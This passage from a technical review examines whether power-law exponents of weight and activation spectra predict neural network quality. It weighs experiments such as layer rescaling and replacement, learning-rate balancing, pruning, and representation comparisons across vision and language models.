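Wilson and colleagues prove that when h is optimal, the free energy falls as κ increases and is lowest in the Marchenko–Pastur limit, where the spectrum is that of random weights. They argue that a network with random weights would not fit a complex training set, so a trained network can only approach this limit. The theory therefore favours the least heavy-tailed spectrum that still fits the data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavier tails are better.

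Wilson and colleagues found that the free energy closely tracked the test loss during training, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 for a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, and 0.99 and 0.97 for two Pythia models. In the ResNet50 networks, test error was lowest when h reached its predicted optimum, and the researchers conclude that h directly measures underfitting and overfitting.

However, they set the constant r using the weights from the epoch with the lowest test error, so this part of the method needs test data. The optimal h makes the mean eigenvalue equal to 1/r, and they had set 1/r to the mean eigenvalue at that epoch. If the model fits the spectrum's mean, h must therefore reach its optimum there, so the agreement at the minimum is not independent evidence for the theory. The close match over the rest of the curve is more informative, though the choice of r also influences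 it.

Setting r separately at each epoch, which requires no test data, gave very poor correlations for the image networks but worked for the language models. In the language models, h stayed near its optimum and κ rose as the test loss fell, so the last layer's spectrum moved towards the Marchenko–Pastur distribution.

### What this implies for the fitted exponent

Two spectra with the same α can have very different free energies. The ten eigenvalues from the worked example have an α of 2.96 and a free energy 0.05 above the minimum, using the best r. With a threshold of 1, nine eigenvalues of 1.05 and one of 106 have the same α, but their free energy is 0.97 above the minimum. This is because free energy also depends on the arithmetic mean, which the largest eigenvalue can dominate.

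If an entire spectrum did follow a power law, α would determine the free energy. For α above 2, the arithmetic mean is (α − 1)/(α − 2) times the threshold and the geometric mean is e^(1/(α−1)) times the threshold. The free energy above its minimum is then

½ · [ln((α − 1)/(α − 2)) − 1/(α − 1)].

This equals 0.22 at α = 2.5, 0.10 at α = 3 and 0.04 at α = 4, so a higher exponent would mean a better model, the opposite of what HT-SR predicts for exponents above 2. The derivation covers only the last layer, so it neither refutes nor supports HT-SR's claims about averages over all layers.

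The theories support computing functions of the whole spectrum, or of all the tail eigenvalues, more strongly than they support reducing the eigenvalues to α. SETOL comes closest to justifying α, but only if the analyst assumes a suitable form for the tail. A fitted exponent may still be a rough substitute for these functions among similar networks, but the case for using it this way remains empirical.

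## Experiments that change the exponent or the layer

Correlations across trained models can't show whether the exponent itself matters, so some researchers have changed one part of a network and left the rest alone. Users need to know whether, and when, α can change a lot without affecting accuracy, or accuracy can collapse without a change in α. Other researchers have used exponents to decide how to train or compress a network, then checked whether the result improved.

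### Rescaling two layers

Because ReLU only sets negative values to zero, multiplying its input by a positive number b multiplies its output by b. Therefore

W₂ · ReLU(W₁x) = (W₂/b) · ReLU(bW₁x).

Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by b and dividing the next layer's weights by b leaves every output unchanged, but it multiplies the first layer's eigenvalues by b² and divides the second layer's by b². Mason-Williams and colleagues point out that the choice of b can make a layer's Frobenius norm, spectral norm or α̂ arbitrarily large or small. α doesn't change, because it depends only on ratios between eigenvalues.

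They add that averaging over the two layers leads to the same conclusion, which is true for plain norms. If both layers have a largest eigenvalue of 4 and b = 10, the new values are 400 and 0.04, and the average rises from 4 to about 200. But the averaged logarithms that Martin, Peng and Mahoney used in their meta-analysis don't change, because log b² and −log b² cancel. The average α̂ changes unless the two layers have the same exponent.

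Rescaling is therefore a good reason to prefer α to α̂ or a single layer's norm. Stable rank and the participation ratio also depend only on ratios, so rescaling doesn't change them either.

### Replacing trained layers

Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced whole layers to change α as well. They built on *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019), which found that some layers of a trained network are "critical" while others are "robust", meaning that the network still works after they are reset to their initial weights.

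Mason-Williams and colleagues changed one layer at a time in their 100 small digit-recognition networks, which had an average test accuracy of 96.8%, and left the other layers as trained. They either reset the layer to the weights it had before training or replaced its weights with new random ones from the same distribution.

| Layer | Mean α after training | Accuracy lost if reset (points) | Predictions unchanged after reset | Accuracy lost if redrawn (points) |
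|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.82 | 39.9 | 57% | 86.9 |
| 2 | 4.21 | 6.3 | 92% | 86.7 |
| 3 | 4.13 | 1.9 | 96% | 86.6 |
| 4 | 4.14 | 1.4 | 97% | 87.4 |
| 5 | 4.19 | 1.7 | 96% | 87.0 |
| 6 | 3.79 | 7.0 | 91% | 86.8 |

Resetting the third layer barely reduced the network's accuracy, while redrawing it reduced accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing. Yet the exponents of reset and redrawn layers looked similar. Within layers, the correlation between the exponent α and accuracy averaged only −0.05.

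No measure computed from the replaced layer alone could have done better, because the initial and redrawn weights are both random draws from the same distribution, so any function of them has the same distribution in both cases. The two sets of weights differ in how well they fit the other layers, which trained alongside the initial weights. In a further test, Mason-Williams and colleagues kept the sizes of the redrawn weights but gave them the signs of the initial weights, and the network recovered some of its accuracy.

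Comparing the layer's outputs before and after the change does separate the two cases. The share of units that switch between active and inactive had an average correlation of −0.78 with accuracy. But this comparison needs input data and the original trained network, so it can't replace α for someone who has only one downloaded model.

### Larger models

For the larger models, Mason-Williams and colleagues redrew each layer ten times. The average correlation between α and accuracy was 0.01 for ResNet34, −0.04 for ViT and GPT-2, and −0.13 for GPT-2 Large.

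Redrawing a matrix often did little harm in these models. In GPT-2 Large, redrawing one of the matrices that feed the attention mechanism reduced next-word accuracy from 43.9% to 43.6% on average, although the new matrices had a mean α of 22.9. These models have residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, so they can often work without a single layer's contribution.

They also tested α as a pass/fail criterion. A replaced layer passed if its α was between 2 and 6, and the network counted as intact if its accuracy stayed within 10% of the original. The rates below come from their results. The counts follow from their percentages for each type of layer or, for the small networks, from the rates.

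| Model | Replaced layers with α from 2 to 6 | Share of these that left the network intact | Share of other replaced layers that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks | about 180 of 1,200 | 44% | 39% |
| ResNet34 | 25 of 370 | 0% | 2% |
| ViT | 12 of 500 | 100% | 84% |
| GPT-2 | 7 of 490 | 71% | 90% |
| GPT-2 Large | 8 of 1,450 | 88% | 97% |

(Mason-Williams and colleagues label the two rates as true and false positive rates. The labels must be wrong, because the 12 ViT layers that passed can't include all of the more than 400 that left the network intact.)

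Passing made little difference to whether the network still worked. The counts for the language models are too small to show whether a good α was slightly worse than a bad one.

### How much replacement can prove

The argument against α is that a measure of quality should not change when the network's function doesn't. Rescaling preserves the function exactly, but replacing a layer does so only approximately. After a reset of the third layer in the small networks, 96% of the predictions stayed the same, but the average loss rose by 0.30, which means the probability given to the correct digit fell by about a quarter in a typical case. Still, the change in α is out of proportion to the damage, since a typical random layer of this size has an α of about 9.

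A defender of HT-SR could reply that the high α is correct because the layer really is untrained, and that the experiment shows only that the network can be accurate without training it. This is a fair defence of α as a measure of whether a layer has been trained, but it weakens α as a measure of the whole network. Replacing the third layer with either its initial version or a new random layer raises the network's mean α from 4.2 to about 5.4 on average. The mean α is the same in both cases, but accuracy is 95% with the initial layer and 10% with a new random one.

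The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because HT-SR doesn't predict that a random matrix with an α of 10 will work better than one with an α of 30. Across the 360 redrawn attention input matrices in GPT-2 Large, α had a standard deviation of about 16, while accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Much of the scatter in α comes from the search for x_min, as it does for other random layers. A more relevant experiment would insert versions of a layer saved at different stages of training, so that α varied because of what the layer had learned.

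A more natural question is whether a layer's α before replacement predicts how much the network needs it. The first table gives limited evidence on this. The first layer is by far the most important to keep and has the highest mean α, while layers 2 to 5 have almost the same exponents. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a low α marked the important layers. However, the first layer takes 784 inputs, so its matrix is less square than those of the next four layers, which probably explains part of its higher exponent.

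Finally, a user choosing between ordinarily trained networks needs α to be informative about quality, but α doesn't have to cause it. Such a user will rarely encounter a network with a layer replaced by random numbers. The replacement experiments can't rule out the correlations found in the contest models, but they do show that these correlations depend on how the networks were produced.

### Training with a chosen exponent

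Changing the exponent and then training the network is a more direct test of causation. Any weight matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values and U and V contain the directions they apply to. Only Σ affects α. Mason-Williams and colleagues fixed Σ in every layer and trained only U and V. They trained ten networks with α between 2 and 6, ten between 10 and 12, and ten between 18 and 20. All three groups reached about 90% accuracy on the digits, compared with 96.8% for ordinary training.

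The three groups may hardly have differed, so this result may not mean that α has no effect. Mason-Williams and colleagues took the singular values from random initialisations whose fitted α fell in the desired range. Such exponents vary mainly with where x_min is placed, so the experiment probably compared nearly identical spectra with different fitted exponents. It shows that an α below 6 brings no benefit when it results from noise in the fit, but not what effect a truly heavy-tailed spectrum would have.

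An experiment in the paper's appendix changes the spectrum much more. Every singular value starts at 1, which makes the spectrum flat, and different parts of the matrix are then free to change. The table gives averages over ten networks after 30 passes through the training data.

| Parts trained | Test accuracy | Mean α |
|---|---|---|
| Σ only | 37.2% | 10.2 |
| U only | 93.2% | about 100,000 |
| V only | 94.9% | about 100,000 |
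| U and V | 95.5% | about 100,000 |
| U and Σ | 96.5% | 26.2 |
| Σ and V | 97.4% | 33.3 |
| U, Σ and V | 97.5% | 34.5 |

(The values near 100,000 come from fitting a power law to eigenvalues that are almost equal.)

The network with the lowest α performs by far the worst, and the best one has an α far above 6. The best network performs slightly better than the ordinary ones, whose α averages 4.2, although the training settings differed. So an α between 2 and 6 is not necessary for good performance on this task.

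The spectrum still matters somewhat, since training Σ as well as U and V reduces the error from 4.5% to 2.5%. In every version that trained Σ, α fell during training as accuracy rose. In the full version, it fell from 249 after the first pass to 34 at the end. But ranking the networks from different runs by their final α would put the worst one first.

### Where the exponent starts

The final exponent also depends on the initial one. Mason-Williams and colleagues started from ten random spectra and gradually made each one flatter, until all singular values were equal, or steeper, until only one was nonzero. Including the originals, this gave 410 networks. After training, networks with a higher initial α tended to have a higher final α.

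Networks with standard initialisations ended training with an α between 2 and 6. Those initialised with flatter spectra ended above 6 and still learned to recognise digits. Networks that started with an α between 1 and 3 stayed there and failed to learn, even though part of that interval lies within the good range. This may be because a layer with such a steep spectrum passes on very little of the input beyond a few directions.

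Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that good models usually have an α between 2 and 6 at least partly because people initialise them in similar ways, and because the usual training algorithm then lowers it. If so, the range at least partly reflects common practice. Comparing α between two networks is safer if they started from the same kind of initialisation, but users often can't tell that from the finished weights.

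They also found that untrained networks with an α between 2 and 6 were no more accurate than other untrained networks. That result adds little, because no one would expect an untrained network to recognise digits.

### What the critique establishes

α does not show whether a network needs a layer, and a good α does not certify that a layer or network works. A simple argument confirms the second point without any random layers. If R is a rotation, replacing W with RW leaves WᵀW unchanged, because RᵀR is the identity matrix. Every eigenvalue, and hence α, stays exactly the same. But the layer's outputs now point in different directions, which the next layer has not learned to read. A random rotation would probably reduce the small digit networks to guessing.

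The broader claim that these measures are unrelated to performance or training is too strong. Trained 512-by-512 layers in the same study had much lower exponents than random ones, so α is clearly related to training. It is also related to performance in some collections of models, but not in others.

HT-SR's developers do not appear to have published a reply to the 2026 paper, although an earlier workshop version, *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant*, had already made the same main argument. Before the 2026 paper, Martin and Hinrichs claimed that measures of a spectrum's shape, "when used appropriately", predict the quality of published models better than any alternative they knew of. That claim is about correlations, so experiments with replaced layers don't directly contradict it. The qualification still matters, because users need to know in advance which uses are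 appropriate.

Martin's later work on grokking relies less on α. In grokking, some small networks fit their training data early but generalise only after much longer training, and they can lose that ability again if training continues. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), Prakash and Martin treated an average α below 2 as an early warning of this collapse. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) calls α a "weaker but important secondary signal". Its stronger signal is the number of "correlation traps", unusually large eigenvalues that remain after shuffling a layer's weights. These appeared at the start of the collapse, and α fell below 2 a little later.

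### Setting learning rates from α

The constructive experiments use α to rank the layers of one network. TempBalance, which Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training*, adjusts each layer's learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes its weights. Martin and Mahoney are among its authors. Before each pass through the data, the method estimates α_i for every layer i and sets the layer's learning rate to

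η · [s₁ + (s₂ − s₁) · (α_i − α_min)/(α_max − α_min)],

where η is the ordinary learning rate, and s₁ and s₂ are usually about 0.5 and 1.5. If η = 0.1 and three layers have exponents of 2, 3 and 4, their learning rates are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The idea is to speed up layers that seem under-trained and slow down those that seem over-trained.

This formula tolerates many errors in α. Adding 1 to every exponent or doubling them all would give the same three learning rates. Zhou and colleagues say they want a stable estimate more than a precise one. They apply the Hill estimator to the top half of each layer's eigenvalues because searching for x_min made training unstable and lowered accuracy.

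The formula is sensitive to a single bad estimate. A fourth layer with an exponent of 22 would get a learning rate of 0.15 and compress the other three into the range 0.05 to 0.06. Errors that depend on a layer's shape don't cancel, so Hu and colleagues could improve the method by measuring every layer through windows of the same shape. *Model Balancing Helps Low-data Training and Fine-tuning* (2024) uses a later variant that bases each adjustment on the layer's distance from the mean exponent. This variant did better than other layer-wise schedules in that study.

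Zhou and colleagues trained three families of image networks on four sets of photographs, with five runs per setting. TempBalance gave higher test accuracy than ordinary training with a tuned learning rate in every setting. It also beat a penalty on the largest eigenvalue in all but two settings, VGG19 and ResNet34 on CIFAR-100. Combining TempBalance with that penalty gave the highest accuracy in every setting. Accuracy was lower when they replaced α in TempBalance's formula with the spectral norm or α̂. The extra calculations added about 6% to the training time of a ResNet18.

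These results show that the learning rates helped, and the comparison with other measures suggests that the choice of α as the measure contributed. A lower or more even α may not have caused the improvement, because the method changes α only through the learning rates, which affect the weights in many other ways. Shuffling the learning rates among the layers would test how much the ranking matters.

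### Setting pruning ratios from α

*AlphaPruning* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies almost the same formula to compression. It averages the exponents of the matrices in each block of a language model (one attention layer and one feed-forward layer), then removes more weights from blocks with higher averages while keeping the total number removed fixed.

One experiment compared α with other statistics on LLaMA-7B, with 70% of the weights removed. OWL, the leading earlier method, bases each block's pruning ratio on unusually large activations and therefore needs data. Within each block, either Wanda or SparseGPT chose which weights to remove. Wanda selects weights by their size and the size of their inputs, while SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. The unpruned model has a perplexity of 5.68 and an average accuracy of 60.1% on seven tasks.

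| Basis for the ratios | Perplexity, Wanda | Perplexity, SparseGPT | Accuracy, Wanda | Accuracy, SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ratio everywhere | 85.77 | 26.30 | 36.7% | 41.5% |
| Spectral norm | 246.84 | 29.01 | 33.2% | 41.1% |
| Frobenius norm | 59.82 | 24.95 | 37.6% | 43.7% |
| Stable rank | 41.24 | 24.91 | 39.7% | 43.0% |
| Entropy of the eigenvalues | 41.15 | 22.02 | 39.4% | 43.5% |
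| α̂ | 27.60 | 20.02 | 43.6% | 43.8% |
| OWL | 24.57 | 19.49 | 43.4% | 44.7% |
| α | 23.86 | 18.54 | 44.4% | 45.5% |

This is good evidence that α contains information that norms and stable rank lack. Its perplexity advantage over OWL is smaller, at 3% and 5%, but α gave lower perplexity than OWL in all 14 comparisons with these two rules across seven LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models, by 1% to 32%. All the pruned versions of LLaMA-7B are still far worse than the original, so the table compares how much each method damages the model.

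Averaging within blocks probably makes the exponents more comparable. Every block of such a model contains the same set of matrix shapes, so any fixed bias due to shape affects all blocks equally and cancels out in the formula. This may be one reason Lu and colleagues got better results from ratios for whole blocks than from ratios for individual matrices. Some bias remains, because matrices with inflated exponents may dominate a block's average.

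A simpler rule might still achieve much of the gain. In LLaMA-7B, both α and stable rank are lower in the early blocks and higher in the later ones, so an obvious baseline would be to prune each successive block slightly more, which requires no eigenvalues. The same depth pattern makes it hard to tell whether the early blocks should be pruned less because their spectra have heavy tails or because later blocks depend on their output.

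Which layers to compress most also depends on the compression method. Lu and colleagues tried low-rank approximation, which discards a matrix's smallest singular values instead of individual weights. Compressing layers with low exponents more worked better, whereas AlphaPruning prunes those layers less. They suggest the results differ because pruning disturbs the whole spectrum, while low-rank approximation leaves the largest singular values intact. A low α therefore indicates how a layer will respond to a particular change, rather than how important the layer is in general.

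### Removing the tail from language models

Shihab and colleagues tested whether the directions in the tail matter by deleting them. In each of four language models, they used the weights alone to select a run of consecutive layers in which α was below 2.5 and the largest singular values were unusually large compared with the smallest. They then removed the top 1% of directions from these layers and compared the damage with the damage from matched edits in random directions.

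In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the tail from only the matrices that determine which earlier words the model attends to lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 25.1 points, from 57.8 to 32.7. The score fell by 14.7 points when the matrices that carry information between words were edited instead, and by 17.2 when the feed-forward matrices were. A matched random edit lowered it by only 2.6. Across four models and five reasoning tests, removing the tail lowered scores more than the average of five random edits in all 20 cases, and the difference was statistically significant in 18.

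The edit that lowered the GSM8K score by 25.1 points raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by only 0.10. Mason-Williams and colleagues judged the redrawn layers in GPT-2 by next-word prediction on similar text, so a layer that looks unnecessary on their test may still matter for other tasks.

The deletions support one of SETOL's premises, that the largest singular values belong to directions the model uses. They provide much weaker evidence about α, because all the layers in the main experiment had low exponents, so the results can't show whether layers with higher exponents would be less sensitive. The random edits also show that the damage depended on which directions Shihab and colleagues removed, not only on the size of the singular values, and α contains no information about directions.

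A separate experiment compared α with a simpler statistic, the participation ratio, in 12 small networks trained on modular arithmetic. The participation ratio completed 80% of its eventual change a median of 360 updates before accuracy did (95% interval 260 to 470), and α did so 290 updates before accuracy (180 to 400). The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but α gave no earlier warning than the participation ratio, which doesn't require a tail window.

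## Activation-spectrum exponents, representation quality and alignment

In the modular-arithmetic networks, the participation ratio was at least as useful as α. For activation spectra, there are likewise several simple alternatives to the rank exponent s. But s matters in theory because the rate at which a layer's variance decays with rank limits how smoothly its activations can change with the input.

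### Many dimensions or a smooth code

When variance decays slowly, many directions hold an appreciable share of it, and later layers can use them to tell more inputs apart. Effective rank measures this directly. If p_i is the share of the variance in direction i, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

The effective rank equals the number of directions if all the eigenvalues are equal and approaches 1 if one direction dominates. Eigenvalues of 9 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.38, compared with a participation ratio of 1.22. The table shows both measures for power-law spectra with 1,000 eigenvalues.

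| Rank exponent s | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 787 | 510 |
| 1 | 180 | 34 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 2.5 |

If every spectrum were an exact power law of the same width, s would determine the other two measures. The three can rank two models differently only if a spectrum departs from a power law or the widths differ. For example, with s = 1 and 4,000 eigenvalues, the effective rank is 425 instead of the 180 in the table. Published values also depend on how effective rank is defined. Arputharaj and colleagues compute the shares from singular values instead of eigenvalues, which would change the 180 to 787.

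The price of slow decay is roughness. Suppose a layer's response is a sum of waves over a stimulus that varies in d dimensions, and slower waves have more variance. The number of waves with a frequency up to f grows as f^d, so the wave of rank n has a frequency of about n^(1/d). A wave's slope is proportional to its frequency. A wave with variance n^(−s) therefore adds about n^(2/d) · n^(−s) to the average squared slope of the response. Over infinitely many waves, this sum is finite only if

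s > 1 + 2/d.

This is the smoothness bound from Stringer and colleagues' mouse study. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the rate that the eigenvalue decay must exceed for the code to be continuous and differentiable. Ghosh and colleagues cite a weaker condition from the mouse study, s > 1, for continuity alone.

In a network of finite width, the average squared slope is always finite. When d = 2, the bound on s is 2. With s = 1, the ratio of the average squared slope to the variance rises from 134 to 1,022 as the layer grows from 1,000 to 10,000 dimensions (in units where the slowest wave has a frequency of 1). With s = 3, the ratio stays near 1.4. The bound therefore describes what happens as a code gains dimensions, and it doesn't divide existing networks into smooth and rough ones. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that s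 may be less informative about the geometry of finite representations.

Meeting the bound doesn't guarantee smoothness either. Shuffling a smooth code's responses among the images leaves the covariance matrix and s unchanged, because the set of responses is the same, but similar images now produce unrelated responses. A classifier trained on the shuffled responses would also fail on new images. An activation exponent can therefore indicate quality only among networks that already share some sensible relation between inputs and outputs.

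Before later analyses revised the exponent for the mouse cortex, researchers had already tested whether a value near 1 helps artificial networks.

### Early tests of an exponent near 1

Nassar and colleagues imposed a 1/n spectrum on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They then tested the networks with adversarial attacks, small changes to an image that an attacker calculates to cause a mistake. From the tenth eigenvalue on, each eigenvalue had a target of γ_n = 10λ₁₀/n, and training added a penalty proportional to the sum of

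(λ_n/γ_n − 1)² + max(0, λ_n/γ_n − 1).

An eigenvalue at twice its target adds 2 to the sum, while one at half its target adds only 0.25, so the penalty mainly discourages slow decay.

The penalty made a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units more robust to both types of attack, although training included no adversarial images. Nassar and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds, tried three penalty strengths, and highlighted the best.

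Nassar and colleagues used a target exponent of 1 throughout, so their experiment can't show that 1 is better than 0.8 or 1.3. The penalty they used to impose this exponent also considerably raised the network's effective dimension, which may explain the greater robustness. In deeper networks, the exponent of the final layer didn't determine robustness by itself. Forcing the second of three hidden layers to have a flat spectrum made a fully connected network more fragile, and imposing a 1/n spectrum on the last hidden layer didn't repair it. In a convolutional network, the same penalty on the last layer did help.

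Ghosh and colleagues studied the general usefulness of a representation rather than its robustness. They tested VGG networks, ResNets and vision transformers, trained with labels or with one of three self-supervised methods, which learn from unlabelled images. They measured quality by training a simple classifier on each network's features for a new task, such as recognising scenes. They reported that networks with s closer to 1 did better on new tasks and were less affected by wrong labels during fine-tuning. The same four researchers later called this measure α-ReQ.

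Their theoretical argument relied on a theorem by Bartlett and colleagues about linear regression with infinitely many features. If the eigenvalues fall as n^(−s) · ln(n + 1)^(−b), a model that fits noisy data exactly can predict well only if s = 1 and b > 1. Such a model needs many weak directions to absorb the noise without affecting predictions much, but the total variance must stay finite. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the theorem allows many other spectra when the number of features is finite. The theorem is a reason to test exponents near 1 in real networks, but it doesn't imply that they will work best.

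### The test on 260 vision models

Arputharaj and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using 260 published vision models. They extracted features from each model's last layer and fitted a linear classifier for each of six image collections. The table gives the rank correlation between each label-free measure and test accuracy. Intrinsic dimension is an estimate of how many coordinates are needed to describe the data locally, based on each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours.

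| Images | s | Distance of s from 1 | Effective rank | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.24 | −0.60 |
| ImageNet | −0.12 | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.63 |
| Food-101 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.38 | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.09 | −0.76 |
| Places-365 | −0.18 | 0.10 | 0.46 | −0.18 |
| EuroSAT | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 | −0.21 |

(The values for s come from an appendix. The main results give different ones, apparently because some entries are in the wrong columns.)

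The three statistically significant values in the third column, for ImageNet, Flowers-102 and EuroSAT, are all positive. They would be negative if an exponent of 1 were ideal, because models further from 1 would then be less accurate. Intrinsic dimension was the most consistent predictor of accuracy, with lower values in more accurate models. It remained significant on five of the six collections after Arputharaj and colleagues controlled for the number of parameters.

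The exponent also depended on the range of ranks used in the fit. On Flowers-102, its correlation with accuracy changed from 0.31 to −0.29 when the fit stopped at half the number of dimensions, and both correlations were significant. Many of the real spectra were nearly flat over most ranks and then dropped sharply. The slope of a line fitted to such a curve depends mostly on how much of the drop falls inside the fitted range.

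These results are strong evidence against using s to choose among a mixed collection of models, but weaker evidence against using it within one architecture. Effective rank also had a mediocre correlation with accuracy in the pooled data, but when Arputharaj and colleagues separated the models into four architecture classes, the correlation was positive and significant in 23 of 24 comparisons, reaching 0.90 for one class on CIFAR-100. They had already dropped s because of its instability, so they did not test it within each class.

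Like stable rank, effective rank may mainly reflect layer width. When it was divided by width, its correlation with accuracy was significantly positive in only one of the 24 comparisons and significantly negative in eight. Dividing by width may overcorrect when spectra are steep, because effective rank then grows more slowly than width. Even so, when two models have the same width, the one with the higher effective rank isn't necessarily better.

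The sign of the correlation also depended on how the models were trained. Effective rank divided by width had a correlation of 0.61 with CIFAR-100 accuracy among 32 self-supervised models and −0.36 among 209 supervised ones. Some self-supervised methods explicitly push features apart to stop them collapsing into a few directions, so a broad spectrum may show that this part of training worked. Supervised training only has to separate the labelled classes and can discard other information.

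Some correlations reflect how the features are tested. On CIFAR-100, the condition number (the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest) had a correlation of 0.33 with the linear classifier's accuracy. The correlation fell to 0.04 when Arputharaj and colleagues instead gave each test image the label of its nearest neighbour. The condition number affects how well the linear fit can be computed, so it predicted the behaviour of that classifier more than the quality of the features.

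### Fit quality in text models

Measures of this kind can also help choose a layer within one model, where differences between architectures do not affect the comparison. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) examined 25 text models with 66 million to 581 million parameters on 13 data sets. The tasks included classifying sentences, comparing pairs of sentences and answering multiple-choice questions. The best layer was often not the last, so they built a score that selects a layer without labels.

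The score is the sum of four terms. One increases with effective rank, one is higher for stable and locally spread-out representations, and one is higher for layers about four fifths of the way through the model. The fourth is higher for layers whose spectra fit a power law badly, as measured by the R² of a straight line through the spectrum on logarithmic axes. The table shows the average improvement over the last layer in 383 evaluations of 12 encoder models, which read a whole text at once.

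| Selection method | Improvement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Full score | 1.20 |
| Without fit quality | 0.72 |
| Without effective rank | 0.00 |
| Without stability and spread | 0.94 |
| Without depth | 0.73 |
| Effective rank alone | 0.45 |
| Best layer, chosen with labels | 3.00 |

Effective rank matters most, because without it the score is no better than always using the last layer. Fit quality contributes 0.48 points, and the depth term, which uses only the layer's position, contributes 0.47.

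Batra and colleagues conclude that fit quality predicts a layer's usefulness better than the exponent's closeness to 1. The experiments in the table show that fit quality adds something to the other three terms, but they can't establish this conclusion because none of them replaces fit quality with the exponent. The exponent is also missing from the paper's main comparison of single measures, which includes effective rank, participation ratio and intrinsic dimension.

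A poor fit doesn't consistently identify the best layer either, and the relationship between fit and layer quality varies by task. On sentence classification, the best layer scored an average of 0.08 higher on the fit-quality term than the last layer. There was no difference on pairs of sentences, and the best layer scored 0.23 lower on judging how similar two sentences are.

Batra and colleagues tested the choices in their formula on the same 383 evaluations, so the gain may be somewhat too high. Tests on four larger models, with up to 4 billion parameters, provide useful independent support, with gains of 0.9 to 5.1 points. For decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, the average gain was only 0.11 points.

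### Forecasting how much data training will need

The strongest results for an activation exponent come from a much narrower problem. Liu and colleagues asked whether the spectrum early in training could predict which batch size would let a language model reach a given loss on held-out text with the fewest tokens. They trained models with different batch sizes and recorded how many tokens each needed.

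Liu and colleagues measured s in the deepest available layer. For models with 12 layers, they fitted it over ranks 100 to 200, a window they had calibrated on models of this size. For deeper models, they moved the window by a fixed rule, to ranks 200 to 400 for 36 layers and 400 to 800 for 48 layers. They argue that larger models learn more directions well, so the part of the spectrum these models are still learning starts at a higher rank.

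Models with a flatter early tail trained more efficiently. Within families of otherwise identical models, the rank correlation between s and the number of tokens averaged 0.97 for 12-layer models and 0.95 for larger ones, which had up to 3.57 billion parameters. Runs with different random seeds gave nearly identical spectra, so random initialisation doesn't explain the differences between batch sizes.

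The correlations are less precise than they look because each family of larger models had only four batch sizes. Four items have only 24 possible orders, and swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.8. The 0.95 is still impressive as an average over several families, and it is better evidence than the 0.97 because the window was chosen partly using the 12-layer models.

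The forecast also depends on when and where the analyst measures s. In the 12-layer models, the correlation peaked about 20% of the way through training. It started strongly negative in three variants and later fell to about 0.5 in three others. In the 36-layer models, the correlations for early and middle layers were weak or had the wrong sign. Someone who applied the method to a new architecture at the wrong checkpoint could therefore choose the worst batch size.

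Liu and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified model that learns a set of waves at different speeds. They prove that if two runs have made the same early progress, the one with the flatter tail reaches a more demanding target sooner, because its weaker waves are less far behind. This fits the main result, but the proof covers the simplified model and not a transformer.

A practical test would compare s with simpler predictors that don't require computing a spectrum, such as the loss after 20% of training or the batch size. Effective rank would be another natural comparison, though Liu and colleagues emphasise the exponent's correlations with token efficiency. If s predicted the final order better than early loss did, it could save training runs even if it weren't a general measure of quality.

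### Exponents that fall and then rise

A low s isn't a good sign at every stage of training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked s and effective rank during the training of two families of language models, OLMo-2 and Pythia. They computed both from the last layer's representation of the final token in each text.

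The spectrum passed through three phases while the loss fell almost steadily. In the first, the representations collapsed onto a few directions. In the second, they spread out, the exponent s fell, and effective rank grew two- to threefold. Towards the end of the second phase, the Pythia models' predictions agreed most closely with the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. In the third, s rose again and effective rank fell, while the models kept improving at answering questions.

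A model can therefore have the same exponent once while s is falling and again while it is rising, with quite different abilities each time. A user with a single finished model can't tell from s alone which phase it has reached. Liu and colleagues' finding that flatter is better applies to a tail window at a particular early stage and doesn't contradict the later rise in s.

Effective rank showed the same phases in reverse, so these results don't favor s over effective rank, but they do show a weakness that both measures share. Li and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance directions from the representations of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. Its accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. Accuracy was 15.5% when they kept only those ten directions and 30.8% when they kept only the top fifty.

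Directions with little variance thus contained most of the information needed for this task. In Shihab and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, removing the leading 1% of directions from some weight matrices did serious damage. The relation between an eigenvalue's size and its importance is not fixed, and it differs between weights and activations.

### Similarity to brains

Researchers first turned to brains for a target exponent, but some studies treat similarity to a brain as a goal in itself and call it alignment. In this sense, a model is aligned if its activations and a brain's responses to the same stimuli predict each other. Alignment can also mean agreeing with human experts, for example about how to classify a case, or pursuing what people intend. A network could closely resemble the visual cortex and still disagree with doctors about an X-ray, so evidence for one kind of alignment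 isn't evidence for the others.

Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues (2025), in *Why All Roads Don't Lead to Rome*, tested whether an exponent near 1 is a general property of human vision. They used brain scans of eight people who each viewed thousands of natural scenes over about a year. In most of the visual areas examined, a power law fitted with an R² above 0.6, and the exponent s was close to 1. In several higher areas, including parts of the temporal lobe, the fit fell below that threshold.

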